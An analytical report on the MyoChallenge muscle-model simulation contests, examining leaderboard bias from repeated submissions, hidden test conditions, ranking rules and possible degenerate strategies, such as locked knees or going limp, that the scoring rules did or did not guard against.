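Teams could submit many times, which adds a bias on top of the random error. In Phase 2 of the 2023 contest, the daily limit allowed each team up to 165 scored attempts. If the best score counts and each attempt faces new random trials, a team can improve its result just by trying again.

The table gives the expected best score of a team whose submissions all have a true success rate of 32%, with 100 trials each.

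| Submissions | Expected luck in the best one (standard errors) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 37% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 39% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 41% |
| 165 | 2.68 | 44–45% |

With 20 submissions of equally good policies, the gain is 1.87 × 4.7, or about 9 points. Most teams probably made far fewer submissions than the rules allowed. The 2025 teams averaged about eight over both phases, and the 2024 teams between five and six. A team in contention for a prize may have submitted much more often than the average.

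Luck on this scale could not have changed the 2023 winner, because GaitNet won 43 more of the 99 episodes than MSKBioDyn. Second place is less certain. If MSKBioDyn's 20% was the best of 20 equally good submissions, its true rate was probably about 14%. CarbonSiliconAI won 9% of its episodes, so if that score came from a single submission, the real gap between the two was about 5 points instead of 11.

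Servette MyoClub's official penalty-kick score was two points below the team's own estimate, which is some evidence that the score was not just a lucky maximum. The best of 20 equally good attempts should have scored well above that estimate. This reasoning holds only if the team tested under similarly hard conditions. Luck could not have affected the soccer ranking in any case, because the team had no rival in Phase 2.

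The bias takes a different form if the server uses the same 100 trials for every submission. Resubmitting an identical policy would then give the same score, so a team could not gain from new draws. But it could keep only the small changes that raised the score, and some of the changes it kept would help only on those 100 trials. The policy would gradually fit those trials even though the team had never seen them, and its score would drop on new ones.

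### Did the final ranking use fresh trials?

A simple remedy for both kinds of bias is for the organisers to have each team choose one final policy, then score that policy once on trials not used for the leaderboard. It is unclear whether they did this in any of the three years.

The evidence suggests that the 2023 challenge had no hidden test after Phase 2. MyoChallenge said Phase 2 led to the final leaderboard, where the system ranked submissions automatically, and its page mentions no further test.

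Wang and colleagues write that the final scores for 2025 are averages over 100 "unseen" trials. "Unseen" rules out trials the teams could practise on, but the ordinary leaderboard also used trials the teams could not see. The organisers recalculated all effort figures after the contest. They might have run the policies again, but they could equally have converted the stored figures, and they mention no new success rates.

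More trials would reduce the problem even without a separate final. With 1,000 trials, the standard error at 32% would fall to 1.5 points, and luck would be expected to add just under 3 points to the best of 20 submissions. The organisers could run these longer tests on only the leading few entries, which would take far less computing than running them on all 562 submissions.

### What hidden conditions can detect

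Despite these weaknesses, hidden conditions are a much better test than Phase 1 alone. In a contest without variation, the same commands always produce the same motion, so a team could record the muscle commands from one successful kick and replay them. The player would score every time without reacting to anything. A small change in the starting posture would make the replay fail, because the recorded commands could not adjust to correct the player's balance.

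Withholding the exact settings also makes it harder to train for the test. A team that knew the hidden mix of keepers could focus on the two moving types, which made up 90% of the trials, and neglect the stationary one. Without that knowledge, it has to prepare for all three. Automated scoring runs the same code on every entry and prevents teams from choosing their best trials.

The hidden mix also makes the winning score more informative. Only about 10 of the 100 trials had a stationary keeper, so even if Servette MyoClub scored in all of those, at least 22 of its 32 goals came against moving keepers, a success rate of at least about 24%. Under the announced mix, about 60 of 100 trials would have had a stationary keeper, and all 32 goals could have come from those.

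Each leaderboard score reveals something about the hidden settings. Suppose a policy scores goals in 34% of trials from any starting position, and its team changes it to stand still whenever it starts outside the announced area. If all starts were inside that area, the score would stay near 34%. If only 16% were, the score would drop to about 5%, and the team would know that the organisers had enlarged the area. It is unknown whether any team did this, but a limit of five submissions a day allows many such tests. Allowing fewer submissions, or changing the settings for the final test, would make them less useful.

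### What stays the same in every trial

Hidden conditions can reveal whether a policy depends on a factor only if they vary that factor. In the penalty kick, the organisers varied the player's starting position and posture and the keeper's behaviour. The ball always weighed 450 grams, and the published list includes no changes to friction, muscle strength or body proportions. In the table-tennis track, by contrast, the hidden paddle masses ranged from 90 to 200 grams, wider than the announced range of 100 to 150.

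All trials also used the same simulator, MuJoCo. It lets touching bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a calculated force, and its tendons do not stretch. The simulated foot grips the ground in the same way in every hidden trial, so a policy that relies on that exact grip would score the same as one with a more general skill, even if only the more general policy could handle a different shoe or surface.

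An easy first test of this dependence would be to vary friction, body mass and muscle strength by a few per cent. A harder test would be to convert the body to another simulator with elastic tendons and a different contact model, then run the same policy there. Interpreting a fall in score would again require a reference policy, because a body with elastic tendons may be harder or easier to control.

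A smaller version of this test would take almost no extra work. MyoSuite's developers corrected the leg models in version 3, so running the 2025 winner on the old and new versions with the same starts and keepers would show how much its 32% depended on details of the old models.

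## Which degenerate strategies did the organisers find or guard against?

Hidden test conditions can expose a policy that works only from certain starting positions or against certain goalkeepers, but not one that earns its score in an unintended way in every trial, as a crab walk at the requested speed did in the 2018 prosthetics contest. The evidence about such behaviour in the MyoChallenge leg tracks varies in strength. Organisers and teams reported some cases, some rules would discourage particular shortcuts, and other shortcuts remained possible under the published rules.

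### Reported: no simulator exploit, and one small kick

The organisers' published accounts record no simulator exploits in the leg tracks. A simulator exploit is a movement that works only because of an error or simplification in the physics, such as pressing a foot into the ground until the contact force throws the body forward. Wang and colleagues describe none in their paper on the 2025 contest or in their abstract, poster and slides on the 2024 one. The contest pages and team rules don't mention any either.

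This is only weak evidence that no team found an exploit. Wang and colleagues describe four entries in detail from a contest with 562 submissions, so an exploit in a low-ranked entry could easily have gone unrecorded. Two workshop talks may also have discussed odd entries, but neither listing includes a summary (Schumacher, *Lesson from MyoChallenge and the future of MyoSuite*, 2024; NeurIPS, *Lesson from MyoChallenge and future of MyoSuite*, 2023).

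Two software changes could have closed an exploit, though nothing links them to one. MyoHub's *2024 NeurIPS* (2024), the code page for that year's submissions, required teams to use MyoSuite 2.8.0 or later for the Phase 2 environment. MyoHub gives no reason for this. Version 3 of MyoSuite corrected several "reset and seed behaviours". A reset sets up the start of a trial, and a seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices. An error in either could make supposedly random trials repeat, which would help a policy that had memorised them.

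The closest reported case comes from the 2025 table-tennis track. LNSGroup found that training with rewards for tracking a target could produce a policy that hit the ball without making a valid return. The team's final reward also included terms for landing the ball on the opponent's side and for keeping the torso upright to prevent "spine collapse". Both problems arose from the team's own training reward, and neither behaviour earned credit in the official score.

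The organisers criticised the winning penalty kick. Wang and colleagues write that Servette MyoClub's player approached the ball slowly and gave it a small kick. They say the result reflects the difference between optimising a competition objective and reproducing human biomechanics. They name two features of human movement, the kinetic chain and the stretch-shortening cycle. In the kinetic chain, the hip swings the thigh forward and the lower leg then whips through faster than the thigh. In the stretch-shortening cycle, a muscle and its tendon stretch just before they shorten, which makes the movement more powerful.

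The small kick looks more like a modest success than a degenerate strategy. The player walked up to the ball, stayed on its feet and kicked it towards the goal, which covers most of the skills the task was meant to test. The team's training reward rose with the ball's forward speed, so the policy had no incentive to kick gently, and the weak kick was probably the limit of its ability. A score of 32% is also too low to suggest that the policy had found an easy way around the task.

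The Phase 1 score is more open to this objection. Wang and colleagues describe the task as requiring a "precisely targeted ballistic strike", but a small kick scored 100% against the stationary keepers in Phase 1, so the score did not test the power of the shot.

Part of the gap between the player and an athlete also comes from the model, which lacks elastic tendons and the arms that a human kicker uses to counter the twist of the trunk.

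### Guarded against: falls, locked joints and stiff muscles

The table lists rules that would discourage a shortcut, along with any purpose the organisers gave. Where they gave no purpose, or one other than preventing the shortcut, the shortcut in the middle column is inferred from how the rule works.

| Rule | Shortcut it discourages | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: two phases | Tuning a policy to one exact set-up | Calibrate difficulty and avoid overfitting |
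| 2023: 12 × 12 m arena | Evading by walking away in a straight line | None |
| 2024: at least 20 m without falling | Toppling or lunging forward | None |
| 2024: pain criterion | Resting on the joints' end stops | Represent pain |
| 2024: total muscle activation | Stiffening all muscles | Estimate metabolic power |
| 2024: no direct control of the prosthesis | Letting the motors do the walking | Realism |
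| 2025: effort | Stiffening all muscles | None |
| 2025: moving goalkeepers | Rolling the ball into a gap that stays open | Make the task harder |
| 2025: 10 s limit in Phase 2 | Walking the ball into the goal | None |

MyoChallenge describes the simulated arena used in 2023 but not what happened at its edge or after a fall. Without a boundary, an evader could have stayed ahead by walking away as fast as the opponent.

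An evader could have earned full marks by dropping to the floor if the software had entered 20 seconds for a fall, as the reconstructed scores suggest it did for every failed chase. It probably did not treat falls this way, because the estimated average evasions for MSKBioDyn and CarbonSiliconAI were short even though their unstable bodies probably fell often.

The 2023 leg leaderboard had no column for effort or pain, although the arm leaderboard listed effort. Judging by the published results, a stiff or painful gait therefore did not count against a team unless it also made the model slower or less stable.

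The 20-metre minimum made lunging useless for climbing the ranking, because a standing body that topples forward moves its centre of mass only about one metre.

MyoSuite does not specify whether a policy had to pass 20 metres in every trial or only on average. A walker with a 1% risk of falling at each 0.7-metre step would pass 20 metres in about 75% of attempts, but would do so ten times in a row only about 6% of the time. Requiring 20 metres in every trial would usually exclude even a policy that averages 53 metres, so MyoSuite more likely meant the average.

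**Pain.** Resting on a joint's end stop can save a lot of muscle work. Suppose a 75 kg body stands on one leg with the knee bent backwards by 5°, the hip above the ankle, and a thigh and shin of 0.4 metres each. The knee is then about 1.7 centimetres behind the line of the body's weight, which bends it further back with a torque of about 13 newton-metres. The joint limit supplies the opposing torque, so the muscles don't have to. If the knee were bent forwards by 15°, as in the earlier example, the muscles would have to supply about 38 newton-metres.

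A locked knee is therefore steady and needs little muscle activation, so a criterion based only on activation would favour it. MyoSuite's rules prevent this by comparing pain before activation when two teams tie on distance and time. The slides by Wang and colleagues leave pain out of the tie-break order, so a team that rested on its joint limits could win a tie on distance because it had used its muscles less.

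Tensing opposing muscles together is an easy way to hold a posture, because it lets a joint resist a push without a well-timed reaction. It would soon exhaust a person, but scoring on success rate alone doesn't discourage it.

In the 2025 table-tennis track, LNSGroup returned 61% of balls with an effort of 0.8473, while BioSyn returned 60% with 0.1297. The square roots of these effort figures give typical activations of 0.92 and 0.36. If these figures are right, LNSGroup's muscles worked near full strength without lowering its success rate. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher effort to the team's decision not to reduce the muscles to a smaller set of control signals. The effort figures may be unreliable, however, because the one published for the soccer winner is impossible.

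Effort would be a poor main criterion, since a limp body uses very little. Wang and colleagues trained four versions of standard learning methods on the penalty kick for 10 million steps each. None learned to stand, walk or kick, and their efforts ranged from 0.09 to 0.33. The policy that scored in every Phase 1 trial had an effort of 0.9265, so ranking by effort first would have put all four ahead of it.

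### Left open: what the published rules would have allowed

The most serious gap in the 2024 rules is that pain counts only if distance and time are tied. A walker that averages 60.1 metres on hyperextended knees therefore beats one that averages 60.0 metres with healthy joints. That 10-centimetre difference is also far smaller than the sampling error of such averages, so luck would usually decide which of the two ranked higher.

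The organisers partly made up for this with the separate physiology award, but it had no effect on the main ranking. The arm track of the same year had a stronger safeguard. Its task was to move an object without dropping or destroying it, so a trial succeeded only if the force on the object stayed below 1,500 newtons. A similar cap on overextension torque would have ruled out walking on locked knees, however far the model got.

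Scoring by distance also leaves loopholes. A walker about to fall can gain up to a metre by falling forwards if the software measures distance at the centre of mass. MyoSuite's published criteria mention falls only in the 20-metre condition. If a trial continued after a fall, a model could walk 20 metres and crawl the rest. The scoring software may well have ended trials at a fall, but this isn't in the rules for the teams.

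**Driving the prosthesis by switching.** By switching quickly between the four sets of parameters, a policy could gain much of the direct control that MyoSuite withheld. For example, a team could give every state in one set a knee target of 5° and every state in another set a target of 60°, both with a stiffness of 99.4 newton-metres per radian. With the knee at 30°, the first set would straighten it with 43 newton-metres and the second would bend it with 52, ignoring damping. Because each switch takes effect at the next time step, the policy could alternate between the sets to produce almost any average torque in between, making the prosthesis's own four-step cycle irrelevant.

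The policy would still have to do this without knowing the knee angle, which limits how well the strategy could work. The task clearly involved some switching, but there is no report of any team using switching to drive the leg directly.

Nothing in the published rules of the soccer track prevented the player from pushing the ball along with its shins. The only condition was that the whole ball ended up inside the net, whereas the kicker of a real penalty may not touch the ball again before another player does. In the table-tennis track, MyoSuite did limit contact, requiring the paddle to hit the ball "once and only once".

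The time limit makes walking the ball into the goal difficult but not impossible. If the ball starts 11 metres from the goal, walking it in at 1.4 metres per second takes 7.9 seconds. That leaves 12.1 seconds to reach the ball under the 20-second limit in Phase 1, and 2.1 seconds under the 10-second limit in Phase 2. The published rules also have no penalty for falling, so a player could topple into the ball and still score. Servette MyoClub guarded against this in its own training by ending episodes when the player lost its balance.

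**Going limp after a miss.** Wang and colleagues report efforts for policies that never succeeded, so their averages must include failed trials. A policy could therefore lower its average effort, without making its successful kicks more efficient, by relaxing every muscle as soon as a trial was lost. If all trials have equal weight and would otherwise take the same effort, a policy that fails in 68 of 100 trials would cut its average by about a third by going limp for half of each failed trial.

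### Does the 10% band work better than a strict order?

The 2025 rule let effort decide between teams whose success rates in Phase 2 were within 10% of each other. MyoSuite's rules for the teams list success rate and then effort without mentioning this band. Table tennis provides the only test of it, since only one soccer team reached Phase 2. The top three teams had these results:

| Team | Published place | Success rate | Effort |
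|---|---|---|---|
| ActingAI | 1 | 64% | 0.1306 |
| BioSyn | 2 | 60% | 0.1297 |
| LNSGroup | 3 | 61% | 0.8473 |

The band affected the ranking, because a strict order by success rate would have put LNSGroup second. But the published efforts don't explain why ActingAI finished ahead of BioSyn. Their success rates were four percentage points apart, which is within 10% whether the organisers measured the gap in percentage points or as a proportion, so BioSyn should have won because its effort was lower.

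One possible explanation is that the organisers ranked the teams by their original effort figures, and the published figures are later recalculations. The two efforts differ by only 0.0009, or 0.7%, so a small change in the formula or a new set of trials could have reversed their order, though multiplying all the figures by the same factor could not. The organisers might instead have treated the two efforts as equal and gone back to ranking by success rate.

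The organisers may instead have compared only neighbouring teams, in a single pass from the top down. By success rate, the initial order is ActingAI, LNSGroup, BioSyn. ActingAI used less effort than LNSGroup and stays first. BioSyn also used less than LNSGroup and moves up to second. This gives the published order, while a second pass would have put BioSyn ahead of ActingAI. The paper doesn't describe the procedure, so this is a guess.

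Pairwise comparisons using the band can also form a circle, which a strict order avoids. Wang and colleagues report that a fourth team scored above 50% but don't publish its effort. Suppose it scored 52% with an effort of 0.10. It would beat BioSyn on effort, BioSyn would beat ActingAI on effort, and ActingAI would beat the fourth team by 12 points, so no team would clearly be first. Measuring the band only from the highest score would solve this, since every team would then be either inside or outside it.

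At low scores, the band can reward doing nothing. If 10% means 10 percentage points, a limp player with no goals and an effort of 0.09 would rank above one that scored in 9% of trials with a higher effort. Teams needed more than 10% in Phase 1 to advance, but the published rules set no minimum for Phase 2. A minimum success rate would prevent this, as the 20-metre rule excluded lunges in 2024.

Despite these problems, the band is the better safeguard against wasteful movement. The 2025 rule gave any team with close rivals a reason to reduce effort, whereas the 2024 order did so only for a team that expected an exact tie on everything else. However, under the 2025 rule a tiny saving in effort can outweigh a real difference in skill. Applied in full, the rule would have let BioSyn's 0.7% lower effort outweigh ActingAI's four extra returns per 100 balls. Adding a band for effort would reduce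 that risk, because only a clear saving could then change the order.

### Peculiar gaits and human recordings

Distance and goals are sparse objectives, which reward an outcome without specifying how to move. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026) cites four earlier works for the observation that policies trained on such objectives often develop "peculiar gaits" or unrealistic postures, or manage only fairly simple tasks. By this account, odd movement commonly results from how muscle-driven models are trained, even without a flaw in the simulator. This observation is about the field in general and isn't evidence about any MyoChallenge entry.

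The usual remedy for an unnatural gait is imitation learning, which MSKBioDyn used in 2024 and Servette MyoClub in 2025. Both teams chose recordings because they made learning easier, and the recordings also made the gait more natural. No rule in either contest required human-like movement, so a team that found another way to learn could cover the same distance with a crab walk and receive the same score.

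MuscleMimic also indicates how closely imitation can reproduce human walking. Its full-body policy performed five recorded walks three times each, and the developers compared the results with measurements averaged over nine people walking at 1.2 metres per second. In treadmill walking, the correlation was 0.90 for joint angles and 0.79 for the turning forces at the joints. In running, it was 0.81 for joint angles. A correlation compares the shape of two curves and ignores their size, so a knee that always bent half as far as a human's could still score a perfect 1. These figures therefore show that the joints moved in roughly the right pattern, but not that the movements were the right size.

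The lower figure for forces points to a limit of the method. Recordings contain no muscle activity, and two opposing muscles can pull gently or hard while the joint follows the same path. The MuscleMimic developers acknowledge "fundamental challenges" in getting realistic muscle activity by imitating movement alone. *Beyond Motion Imitation* (Liu, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem and asks whether human motion data is sufficient to explain how people control their gait.

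Imitating recorded movement discourages a crab walk or a dragged leg, because the body is visibly in the wrong position, but it barely discourages stiff muscles or a knee pressed lightly against its end stop, because the posture can still match the recording almost exactly. Only a measure of effort or joint torque can detect those faults, and such measures hardly ever affected a team's place in the leg tracks.
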